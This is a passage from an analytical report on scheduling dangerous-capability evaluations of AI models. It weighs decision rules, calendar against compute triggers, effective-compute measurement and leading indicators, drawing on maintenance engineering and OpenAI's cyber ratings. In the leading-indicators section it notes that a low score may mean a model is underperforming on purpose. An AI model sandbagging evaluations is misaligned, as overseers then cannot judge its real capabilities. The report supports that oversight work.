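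Ben-Haim concedes that one can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming that the decision maker believes in a suitable limit on the uncertainty, but he replies that real decision makers cannot adjust their beliefs to fit. Suppose a developer believes that the hazard could be as high as 0.1 and can accept a cost of at most 2 a month. Minimax still gives an interval of 0.63 months, although its worst-case cost is 3.16. Info-gap analysis gives an interval of one month, which has a higher worst-case cost of 3.5 but keeps the cost within 2 for hazards up to 0.04. The 0.63-month interval does so only for hazards up to 0.026.

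Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right that two developers with the same beliefs about the hazard can end up with different schedules. Whether the info-gap schedule is better depends on what happens when the cost exceeds 2. If the developer would have to abandon the project, it makes sense to keep the cost within that limit for as many hazards as possible. If 2 is just a round number somebody chose for planning, the developer has added 0.34 a month to its worst-case cost for no good reason.

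When the limit is generous, the most robust interval can give more protection than the developer needs. With r = 4, that interval is half a month, which guards against hazards up to 0.16, but a developer may be confident that the hazard is at most 0.1. Any interval between 0.31 and 1.29 months then keeps the cost within 4 for every hazard up to 0.1, and the developer can use regret to choose among them. The interval that minimises absolute regret, 1.15 months, is in this range.

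Ecologists have argued over whether info-gap theory was needed. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended it in a letter that Technion's list of ecological papers titles *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, answered that the "radius of stability", a measure of local robustness dating from about 1960, had filled any such gap decades earlier. This dispute is more about credit than about schedules. An old rule can still be useful to a developer, and the constant-hazard formula is just as accurate even though it is a case of maximin.

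The range of compute thresholds the developer applies maximin to matters more than info-gap's equivalence with maximin. Placing the evaluation rounds around the guessed threshold is a maximin schedule for thresholds between 12.5 and 800 times today's compute, while spreading them over the plan is the maximin schedule for all thresholds within the plan.

### Robustness around a poor estimate

Sniedovich also objects that the analysis is local. Info-gap theory is meant for cases in which the estimate may be badly wrong, but it measures robustness outward from that estimate and stops at the first failure.

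His 2009 review gives an example with two options, A and B, each of which must give a reward of at least 3. If u is the error in the estimate, the rewards are 4.2 + 6u² − 6|u| for A and 3.4 − 4u² for B. Option A falls below 3 only when the size of the error is between 0.28 and 0.72, and meets the requirement again for larger errors. Option B fails for every error larger than 0.32. Info-gap analysis ranks B higher because B first fails at a slightly larger error, although A gives the larger reward except when the size of the error is between 0.2 and 0.4.

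Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets expand, usually without limit, and nobody has to assume that the estimate is correct. This reply succeeds for a constant hazard. An interval that is acceptable at a hazard of 0.04 is also acceptable at every lower hazard, so it cannot fail at hazards below the estimate. Above 0.04 the loss rises gradually, and intervals that already failed at a lower hazard do not become acceptable again.

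The reply fails for the compute threshold. The sets do expand to cover the whole plan, but robustness depends only on the largest set that contains no failure, and that set ends at a factor of eight from the guess. The ranking is the same whether a capability at twice today's compute goes unnoticed for five months or fifteen. A developer who uses the method here needs good evidence for the guess, and the existing evidence on thresholds is not good enough.

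Sniedovich also objects to the common description of info-gap analysis as a way of finding out how wrong an estimate can be. He argues that knowing how far the truth could safely be from the estimate doesn't reveal how far away it actually is. This objection applies even when the hazard is constant. If a developer lowers its estimate from 0.01 to 0.002, it can report that its monthly schedule tolerates a twentyfold error instead of a fourfold one, but the highest hazard the schedule can tolerate is still 0.04. Publishing the tolerable hazard is therefore less misleading than publishing the tolerable error.

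Ben-Haim also defends info-gap analysis with what he calls proxy theorems. Under certain conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to meet the requirement, even when the probabilities are unknown. The constant-hazard model satisfies those conditions. A monthly schedule meets the limit of 2 whenever the hazard is at most 0.04, and any other interval meets it only up to a lower hazard. Monthly testing is therefore at least as likely as any other interval to meet the limit, whatever the probability distribution of the hazard. This guarantee, which neither minimax nor minimax regret provides, is the best argument for using info-gap analysis when the hazard is constant and the cost limit is real.

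Placing the rounds around the guessed compute threshold maximises the chance of success only if thresholds near the guess are more likely than distant ones. Davidovitch and colleagues say their sets express the decision maker's beliefs about variation around the estimate, but Ben-Haim insists that the sets imply nothing about likelihood. Without a claim about likelihood, a developer has no reason to favour a round for a threshold at 200 times today's compute over a round for one at 2,000 times.

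Troffaes and Gosling (2012), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, offer a more modest defence. They compared info-gap theory with Bayesian statistics and with imprecise probability, which, like Fischer's method, uses a set of distributions. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is "maximal" for a suitably chosen set, meaning that no other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. This protects the developer from a clearly bad choice, but many schedules can pass the test. In the running example, it rules out only the dominated intervals, which are those shorter than 0.63 months or longer than 6.3 months.

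Hayes and colleagues share Sniedovich's doubts. In a passage quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they warn ecologists against using the theory as a default under severe uncertainty. They criticise its dependence on the estimate, its local analysis and its ad hoc use of plausibility, as well as arbitrary error models (the rules for how the sets widen).

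The error model can change even the constant-hazard answer. Suppose the cost of a round is also uncertain, and that the sets allow the same percentage error in c and in the hazard. The estimates are c = 1 and λ = 0.01, and r is 2. If both are too low by a fraction α, the monthly cost is

(1 + α)(1/τ + 0.25τ)

The interval that tolerates the largest α is now two months. At that interval, both quantities can reach twice their estimates before the cost exceeds the limit, whereas at one month they can be only 60 per cent above them. Two months is also the best interval for the estimated hazard, so the estimate again determines the schedule. But a developer usually knows the cost of a round far better than the hazard, which is a good reason to widen the sets mainly in the direction of the hazard and to test closer to once a month.

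## Compute milestones compared with calendar dates

Under a compute milestone, a developer runs a round of evaluations each time effective compute has grown by a set factor, rather than on set dates. The two kinds of rule give the same schedule while effective compute grows at a steady rate. If it grows 9× a year, for example, testing every six months means testing each time it triples. The schedules differ when growth speeds up or slows down. If growth rises to 81× a year, effective compute grows ninefold between six-monthly rounds. If training pauses, a developer who waits for compute to triple stops testing.

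### Equal ratios for an unknown scale

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once effective compute passes some threshold, which could be anywhere from today's compute to 100 times as much. The developer cannot locate the threshold, but can limit how far compute grows past it before an evaluation round detects the capability.

Let x_k be the compute at round k of n, with x_0 as today's level and x_n = R·x_0. If the capability appears just after round k − 1, compute grows by a factor of x_k/x_(k−1) before the next round. These n ratios multiply to R, so the largest is at least R^(1/n), and it equals R^(1/n) only when all the ratios are equal.

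A developer who tests each time compute grows by a factor of r will find any capability before compute has grown by more than that factor since the capability appeared, provided the tests don't miss it. Covering an R-fold range of compute takes ln R/ln r rounds, rounded up. For a hundredfold range, that means 4 rounds at r = 4, 7 at r = 2 and 12 at r = 1.5. Four rounds spaced by equal amounts of compute would be much worse for a capability that appears just above today's level, because the first test would come only after compute had grown about 26-fold.

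Evaluations spaced at equal ratios of compute can also be scheduled without fixing a horizon in advance. Widening the compute range from 100-fold to 10,000-fold raises the number of fourfold rounds from 4 to 7 but does not move the early rounds. In Derman's minimax schedule, by contrast, a longer planning period changes the timing of every round.

### Three rules at three rates of growth

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates how gains in compute and algorithms multiply. If compute grows 3× in a year and algorithms become 3× more efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 81×. These figures are illustrative, but the one for compute is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the growth of compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI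 in a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, its list of publications. Spending covers more than training runs, so it is only a rough guide.

The table compares three rules at these two rates and at 2× a year, which stands for a developer whose scaling has almost stalled. Under the third rule, the developer tests after six months or fourfold growth, whichever comes first, and restarts both counts after each round.

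| Growth a year | Rule | Longest gap (months) | Largest growth between rounds | Rounds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Every six months | 6 | 1.4× | 2 |
| 2× | Every fourfold growth | 24 | 4× | 0.5 |
| 2× | Whichever comes first | 6 | 1.4× | 2 |
| 9× | Every six months | 6 | 3× | 2 |
| 9× | Every fourfold growth | 7.6 | 4× | 1.6 |
| 9× | Whichever comes first | 6 | 3× | 2 |
| 81× | Every six months | 6 | 9× | 2 |
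| 81× | Every fourfold growth | 3.8 | 4× | 3.2 |
| 81× | Whichever comes first | 3.8 | 4× | 3.2 |

The fourfold rule performs worst when compute grows slowly. A capability that appears just after a round can then go undetected for two years, at a cost of 1,200 in the running example. The combined rule prevents this and also keeps compute growth between rounds within 4×. It adds no rounds to a six-month schedule until growth passes 16× a year, the rate at which compute grows fourfold in six months.

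Restarting both counts reduces the number of rounds the developer must budget for. If the developer ran the two schedules separately, compute growth of 9× a year would require 3.6 rounds a year instead of 2, and the longest gap would still be six months.

Both numbers in the combined rule are too loose for the costs in the running example. At growth of 9× a year, the fourfold rule gives a gap of 7.6 months, longer than the best interval even at the lowest hazard in the range. The two-month interval that minimises relative regret corresponds to growth between rounds of 1.4× if the annual rate is 9×, and 2.1× if it is 81×. A developer with these costs would therefore want a milestone of twofold growth or less.

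### Whether the danger follows time or compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an international pause in AI development, separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and builds up each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and builds up with each unit of capability gained. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

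Gan's hazards are chances of a catastrophe, but the chance that a capability emerges can also be divided into a part that depends on calendar time and a part that depends on compute. Users find new prompts and tools over time, whether or not anyone is training a larger model, while emergence through scale happens only as compute grows. Late detection may do the same harm for each month the capability goes undetected, or the harm may depend on how far past the threshold the model has been trained.

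Suppose effective compute doubles g times a month and the chance of emergence is p per doubling. The monthly hazard is then pg, and the square-root rule gives an interval of

√(2c/(pgd))

Faster growth shortens this interval, but less than in proportion. If the harm also depends on compute, at e per doubling since emergence, then d equals eg and the interval becomes

(1/g) × √(2c/(pe))

This is always the same number of doublings, so a compute milestone is exactly right. The table shows how the interval should change when growth rises from 9× to 81× a year, which doubles g.

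| | Harm builds up per month | Harm builds up per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of emergence per month | Interval stays the same | Interval shortens by 29 per cent |
| Chance of emergence per doubling | Interval shortens by 29 per cent | Interval halves |

In the two mixed cases, the best schedule lies midway between the two rules. Either rule, if set perfectly for the old growth rate, would cost 6 per cent more than necessary at the new one. Where hazard and harm both follow the same clock, using the other clock costs 25 per cent more than necessary. That penalty is modest compared with the losses from misjudging the hazard by a factor of a hundred.

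The penalty is larger when growth changes more. If growth changes from 2× to 81× a year, the penalty is 46 per cent in the mixed cases and, with the wrong clock, more than 200 per cent in the other two. Slowdowns are worse for compute milestones, because the wait for the next round increases without limit as growth approaches zero.

### Gaps inside a training run

Compute grows exponentially from one generation of models to the next, but within a single training run it usually accumulates at a fairly steady pace. Milestones set at equal ratios of compute are therefore spaced very unequally in time during a run.

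Suppose the last model a developer tested used 1 unit of effective compute, and the next run will use 4 units over four months at a constant rate. After one month, the new model has used as much compute as the old one. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the next round is due when the run ends, so the last three months pass without a test. If it tests at every twofold increase, a round takes place after two months, and the last two months still pass without one. In general, if rounds are due at every r-fold increase and one falls due when the run ends, the untested share at the end of the run is 1 − 1/r.

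Compute milestones may leave the finished model untested. Suppose a developer runs a round of evaluations each time training compute quadruples, with rounds due at 4 and 16 units. If training ends at 9 units, the finished model has 2.25 times the compute of the version that the developer tested, but no round is due before it goes into use. A developer who relies on compute milestones therefore also needs a round at the end of every training run.

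Calendar dates do better here. Monthly rounds during the four-month run would take place at 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute, so compute would at most double between rounds. If the developer can run only one round between the first unit and the end, holding it halfway through those three months, at 2.5 units, minimizes the longest delay. A twofold rule would put the round at 2 units, making the longest gap two months instead of one and a half.

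A delay in detecting a dangerous capability may do less harm during training, because customers can't yet use the model, although a thief could steal it and staff may already be working with unfinished versions. If each month of delay did a quarter of the usual harm, the best interval between evaluations would double. But if the hazard were also four times as high during training, as it might be when a capability depends on scale, the best interval would stay the same.

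Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that large pre-training runs take months. According to separate Epoch AI data, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. For a given milestone, a longer run leaves a longer untested stretch at the end.

### How to measure effective compute

A compute milestone is measured in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. To find the gain, a developer picks a reference training method and works out how many times the new model's training compute that method would need to match its performance. A model trained with twice as much compute as its predecessor, and twice the efficiency, has four times the effective compute and so passes a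 fourfold milestone.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6× a year for models of fixed size and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Epoch AI's best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute so far.

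The next table combines these estimates with a training compute growth rate of 5× a year, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Months to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 8× | 8.0 |
| 2024 estimate from 231 models | 2.7× | 13× | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 50× | 4.3 |
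| MIRI | 60× | 300× | 2.9 |

The highest efficiency gain is almost 40 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of three because they depend on the logarithm of growth. Part of the spread also arises because the estimates measure different things. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to estimate that total effective compute grows about 10× a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes 7.2 months, which is close to Anthropic's illustrative case.

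Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level.

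An efficiency gain therefore depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all with one later improvement that doubles efficiency at every scale. Efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against the plain Transformer. If training compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate they use, the same models reach a fourfold milestone every 8.8 months with the LSTM as the reference and every 11.8 months with the plain Transformer. If a rule doesn't name its reference method, a developer could therefore delay a round by three months by choosing the plain Transformer.

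Scale also makes it hard to predict when the next milestone will come. Developers usually test a new method's efficiency on small models before an expensive run. If the gain grows with scale, as it did for the Transformer, these tests understate it. In the experiments, the gain at the demanding level was 3.7 times the gain at the modest one, so a developer relying on the modest result would have underestimated the gain by almost a full fourfold milestone.

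Forecasts can also overestimate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements and predicted a total of 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. This error is less dangerous because it leads the developer to test too early.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual formula for effective compute because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. In the extreme case it describes, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. The formula would then show effective compute growing after hardware stopped growing, and a developer would hold evaluation rounds with nothing new to find. It is uncertain how closely real progress resembles this case. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used small amounts of compute and that the conclusions about modern models extrapolate across five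 orders of magnitude.

Developers can also estimate efficiency from the models they have already trained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many tests on one capability scale, then measures how much each year reduces the compute needed for a given level or raises the capability reached with a given amount of compute. It had too few models to determine whether the gains depend on compute scale. A single developer has even fewer models, but it knows exactly how much compute it used to train them, while outsiders have to guess.

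### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why raw training compute is a poor basis for scheduling evaluations. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pre-training). New methods for teaching models to reason made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training.

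Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Tripling such a model's post-training compute raises its total compute by only 2 per cent, so a rule based on total compute would ignore the change. Yet Epoch AI judged the benefit to be at least as large as that of tripling pre-training compute.

The same analysis found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 had been the last model tested, a rule requiring a new round of evaluations at each fourfold increase in raw compute would not have required one for any of those models, while a six-month rule would have required five rounds in that time. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, partly because post-training would soon be too large a share of the total to keep growing so fast.

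Effective compute should reflect these gains, since a model that matches its predecessor with a tenth of the pre-training is ten times as efficient, a gain of more than one and a half fourfold milestones. But Epoch AI's later review found that none of the published estimates fully captures post-training, because too little information about it is public. Developers have that information for their own models, but they still have to decide what to count. A large model may generate training data for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the large one's training compute. The choice can matter a great deal, since DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

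More inference compute, the compute a model uses while working on a task, can raise performance without further training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger inference budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks. They also let the models submit repeated answers and, in some conditions, told them whether an answer was correct.

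| Set of tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two sets varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. The computer-security results matter more for dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The models could detect when they had succeeded, which makes the exercises easier than some real tasks, but an attacker often can too.

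A model can become more dangerous simply because inference gets cheaper and users can afford more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a way around legal thresholds for training compute, and a developer's milestones have the same gap. Counting inference compute too would help for a while, but *Beyond Training* warns that better algorithms also reduce the inference compute that a given capability requires, so any fixed level would become outdated.

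Training compute is still useful as a trigger for testing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance models reach after post-training rises consistently with pre-training compute, even though their scores before post-training often do not. A developer who has used much more compute therefore has good reason to expect new capabilities. But capabilities can also improve without more pre-training, because a model can move closer to the best performance reached with its amount of compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by risk, similarly says that training compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". Growth in compute can therefore make a round of testing necessary, but a lack of growth should never be a reason to cancel one.

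### When to use each clock

Calendar dates suit a developer who keeps one base model and changes its tools, prompts and post-training. They also work well during a long training run, and for any developer who cannot measure effective compute well enough for an auditor to check. Compute milestones are better when compute grows quickly or irregularly and the capability depends on scale. A developer facing both situations can evaluate at whichever comes first, the date or the milestone, and run an extra round at the end of each training run and after any major change in post-training.

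Even the combined rule offers little protection against a sudden discovery. If compute is growing slowly and, the day after an evaluation round, someone finds a prompting technique that gives an existing model a dangerous skill, the developer may not learn of it for six months. Whether rounds are scheduled by compute or by date, only shorter intervals can reduce this delay.

Very fast growth causes a different problem, because evaluation rounds take time. At 81× a year, effective compute grows 1.7-fold during a six-week round. As with a limit on delay, the length of the round adds to the gap, so under a fourfold rule a capability could go unreported until compute had grown almost sevenfold. To keep the total within fourfold, the developer would have to start a round at every 2.3-fold growth, or about every ten weeks, which would leave the evaluation team less than a month between rounds.

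Capability may also accelerate without a matching change in compute. In Gan's illustrative scenario, installed compute doubles every six months while AI systems take over more of the research. Capability rises in 18 months from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, but it takes about 15 months to get halfway. Evaluation rounds take place at months 12 and 24 under a fourfold rule based on installed compute, and at months 12 and 18 under a six-month rule, so neither schedule includes a test during the second half of the rise. Effective compute might reflect the acceleration, but only if the developer updated its efficiency estimate every few weeks, which requires frequent measurements of what the models can do.

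## Evaluations triggered by leading indicators

A developer can watch a leading indicator, a measurement that takes little effort to run and that the developer expects to move before the dangerous capability appears, and hold a full evaluation round when the indicator crosses an alarm level. For example, scores on easy hacking exercises might rise months before a model can break into a well-defended network. Under a schedule based on calendar dates or compute milestones, the developer holds a full round whether or not anything about the model suggests danger.

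The two stages differ greatly in how long they take. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice at leading AI companies, automated benchmarks take days. Testing for a specific dangerous skill can take a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold, and longer if the first results need expert review. Some developers monitor indicators throughout training, and Microsoft's safety policy includes an indicator rule. A score far above the trend of earlier models is a reason to investigate. So is an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

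### The warning interval

Maintenance engineers schedule checks of this kind to leave enough time for a repair before the machine fails. Many machines show signs of trouble before they fail, as when a worn bearing starts to vibrate. In its maintenance guidance, the ship-classification society ABS (2018) marks two points in such a failure: P, when a check can first detect the problem, and F, when the machine stops doing its job. The time between them is the P–F interval. If it lasts six months and an engineer checks every month, at least five months remain after discovery, and the repair must take less time than that.

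For an AI model, P is the moment when the indicator reaches its alarm level and F is the moment when the dangerous capability appears. The time between them is the warning interval, W. In the worst case, the indicator reaches its alarm level just after a check, so the developer learns of it one full check interval later. The developer then needs time for a full round and more time to put safeguards in place. The safeguards will be ready before the capability appears if

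check interval + evaluation time + time to put safeguards in place ≤ W

The hazard λ does not appear in this rule. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, makes the same point about aircraft parts. Failures may begin at random, but how often to check for them depends on how fast they progress. Likewise, a capability that might start to develop next month needs the same check interval as one that might start in ten years, if both take equally long to become dangerous.

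But the developer has to know W. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024) gives the example of a brake pad that lasts another 40,000 miles once it has worn down to a sixteenth of an inch. Inspections every 10,000 miles leave plenty of time to replace it. Brake pads wear steadily, so one interval suits them all. NAVAIR considers a single schedule easy to set when parts of the same kind take 650, 700 and 920 hours to fail after the first sign. If the times vary widely and safety is at stake, it tells analysts to plan for the shortest. If analysts cannot find a reasonably consistent interval, it tells them to look for an earlier sign or use another kind of maintenance. ABS recommends leaving no more than half the expected interval between checks, and less if the estimate is doubtful.

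A full round of evaluations held soon after an alarm may find nothing dangerous, because the capability has not appeared yet. The developer holds the round to find out whether the warning is genuine and how close the danger is. If the developer starts work on safeguards only after a round finds the capability itself, it loses the extra time the warning gave it to prepare.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

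OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes High and Critical levels for computer security. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the company's first High rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

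The two announcements were just under seven months apart. Suppose a developer had used the High rating as its alarm for the Critical level and needed one month for evaluation and three for safeguards (illustrative figures). That would leave about three of the seven months, so checks at most three months apart would be frequent enough. If the warning time W were only three months, even continuous monitoring would not be enough, because the response would take four. The developer would have to respond faster. If it prepared safeguards in advance and could introduce them in one month, monthly checks would be enough.

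These are announcement dates, and the capabilities may have appeared earlier. The first rating was also precautionary, so the February model may not have reached the High level. OpenAI had already disclosed on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra after evaluations over the previous few days. Counting to that date makes W six months and the longest safe check interval two months.

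The August date also roughly indicates how long a response takes. OpenAI took 25 more days to move from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating, which is close to the one month assumed for evaluation. It released the model two days later with significantly stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Three months for safeguards may therefore be too pessimistic, although the dates don't show when OpenAI began working on them.

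The step up to High came with less warning. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking tasks) rose from 27 per cent for an August 2025 model to 76 per cent for a November one. The High rating followed two to three months later. A developer with an alarm level of 50 per cent would have learned of the crossing in November, too late for a four-month response. With an alarm level of 25 per cent, it would have had about six months' notice, but it could not have known in advance that 25 per cent was the right level.

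### When the warning interval varies

Delay-time models, which Christer introduced in 1976 for building maintenance, treat the warning period as random, whereas the P–F method treats it as constant. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* explains that these models divide a failure into two stages. The first lasts until an inspection could detect a defect, and the second, the warning period or "delay time", runs from then until the failure.

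The same approach gives the share of cases, q, in which an indicator warns the developer in time. Let s be the check interval and R the response time, meaning evaluation plus safeguards. The indicator is equally likely to cross its alarm level at any moment between two checks, so the wait x until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. The warning comes in time if W is longer than x + R. Averaging over x gives

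q = (1/s) ∫₀ˢ P(W > x + R) dx

The table applies this formula to a response time of four months and three distributions of W, each with an average of seven months. In the last column, W has an exponential distribution, so once the alarm level is crossed, the capability has the same chance of appearing each month until it appears.

| Check interval (months) | q if W is always 7 months | q if W is anywhere from 4 to 10 months | q if W is exponential |
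|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

If a response takes four months and the warning interval W, the time from the leading indicator to the dangerous capability, is always seven months, checks every three months catch every case in time. If W is exponentially distributed with a mean of seven months, the same checks catch fewer than half. Even continuous monitoring then fails in 44 per cent of cases, because the capability appears before the response is complete. To set a schedule, a developer therefore needs to know how short the warning interval can be, as well as its average.

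Checks can also fail. Wang reports that the case studies did not support the assumption that inspections always detect a defect. In one of his examples, an inspection detects a defect with probability 0.7. If an indicator check is equally reliable and the developer has time for three monthly checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a single check in those three months. The 97 per cent figure assumes that the checks fail independently. If a set of prompts fails to bring out a skill one month, the same prompts may well fail again the next, so a different test can be more useful than a repeat.

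### What a fallible indicator is worth

Unless q is 1, some capabilities will appear without a timely warning. To find those, a developer needs backstop evaluations, full rounds held on fixed dates even if no indicator has crossed its alarm level. Capabilities that escape the indicator appear at a rate of (1 − q)λ a month. With backstop rounds every τ months, the monthly cost is

c/τ + (1 − q)λdτ/2

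and the best interval is

τ = √(2c/((1 − q)λd))

This is the square-root rule with the interval multiplied by 1/√(1 − q). The table uses the running example (c = 1, d = 50) with a hazard of 0.01 a month. Its last column shows the monthly saving from having the indicator, which is the most a developer should pay for it each month.

| Share of cases caught in time, q | Backstop interval multiplied by | Backstop interval (months) | Monthly cost without the indicator's own cost | Most the indicator is worth a month |
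|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An indicator that catches 90 per cent of cases removes the same share of the unwarned hazard, but the developer still needs almost a third of the original rounds. One that catches half of all cases lengthens the interval between rounds by only 40 per cent. The formula is slightly pessimistic because it treats a late warning as no warning. An alarm that comes too late for safeguards to be ready may still lead the developer to discover the capability before the next backstop round.

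False alarms add to the cost of an indicator. If the indicator costs m a month to run and raises φ false alarms a month, each triggering a full round of evaluations at cost c, the developer pays m + φc a month. At q = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.01, an indicator that costs nothing to run could raise about eight false alarms a year before their cost exceeded the saving. At q = 0.5, the limit is between three and four a year.

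A round held after a false alarm can also find a capability that gave no warning, so the developer can restart the countdown to the next backstop round. With q = 0.9 and one false alarm every two months on average, restarting it lowers the monthly cost from 0.82 to 0.61, not counting m.

The timing rule for checks does not depend on the hazard, but the backstop interval and the indicator's value do. An indicator with q = 0.9 is worth 0.22 a month at a hazard of 0.001 and 2.2 a month at a hazard of 0.1. If it costs 0.5 a month, it is worth buying at the higher hazard but not at the lower one.

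If q is also uncertain, the rate of unwarned emergence has a wider range. For q between 0.5 and 0.9 and a monthly hazard between 0.001 and 0.1, the rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.05 a month, a 500-fold range. The backstop interval that minimises relative regret is then 4.2 months, and the loss can reach 2.5 times the minimum, compared with 1.7 times when only the hazard is unknown. A developer who uses minimax has to assume the lowest plausible q. If that is 0.5, the minimax interval lengthens from 0.63 to 0.89 months. If it is zero, the interval does not lengthen.

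### Candidate indicators

Some developers are trying out tasks of graded difficulty or giving partial credit for progress on hard ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Task length is a convenient measure of difficulty. Suppose the alarm level is a time horizon one quarter as long as a skilled person would need to carry out an attack. The warning time W is then the time the horizon takes to double twice. That is 14 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, but only 7.2 months at the more recent figure of 3.6 months. If the response takes four months, the longest safe interval between checks falls from 10 months to 3.2. An alarm level of half the dangerous length would give only 3.6 months' warning at the faster rate, which is too short for a four-month response.

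Measurement error can be larger than the warning interval. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate.

Pretraining loss is another candidate because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it is consistently linked to capabilities. A developer could trigger evaluations at a loss slightly higher than the level at which it expects the dangerous capability to emerge, but it would have to know that level for its current training data. Developers also cannot use loss to detect skills that users bring out later with new prompts or tools. The Frontier Model Forum lists perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a possible indicator, but warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on specific benchmarks will translate into real-world capabilities.

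A fine-tuning probe tests whether a model could easily learn a skill. The developer trains a copy of the current model briefly on the dangerous task, or on a harmless equivalent. If a little training is enough, a later model may have the skill without it. The developer should train several copies, because chance can determine whether any one succeeds, as it did in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. If 3 of 20 copies succeed, a developer who trained only one would miss the warning 85 per cent of the time. However, the experiments of Zhao and colleagues did not involve dangerous skills or measure how far ahead such a probe would warn.

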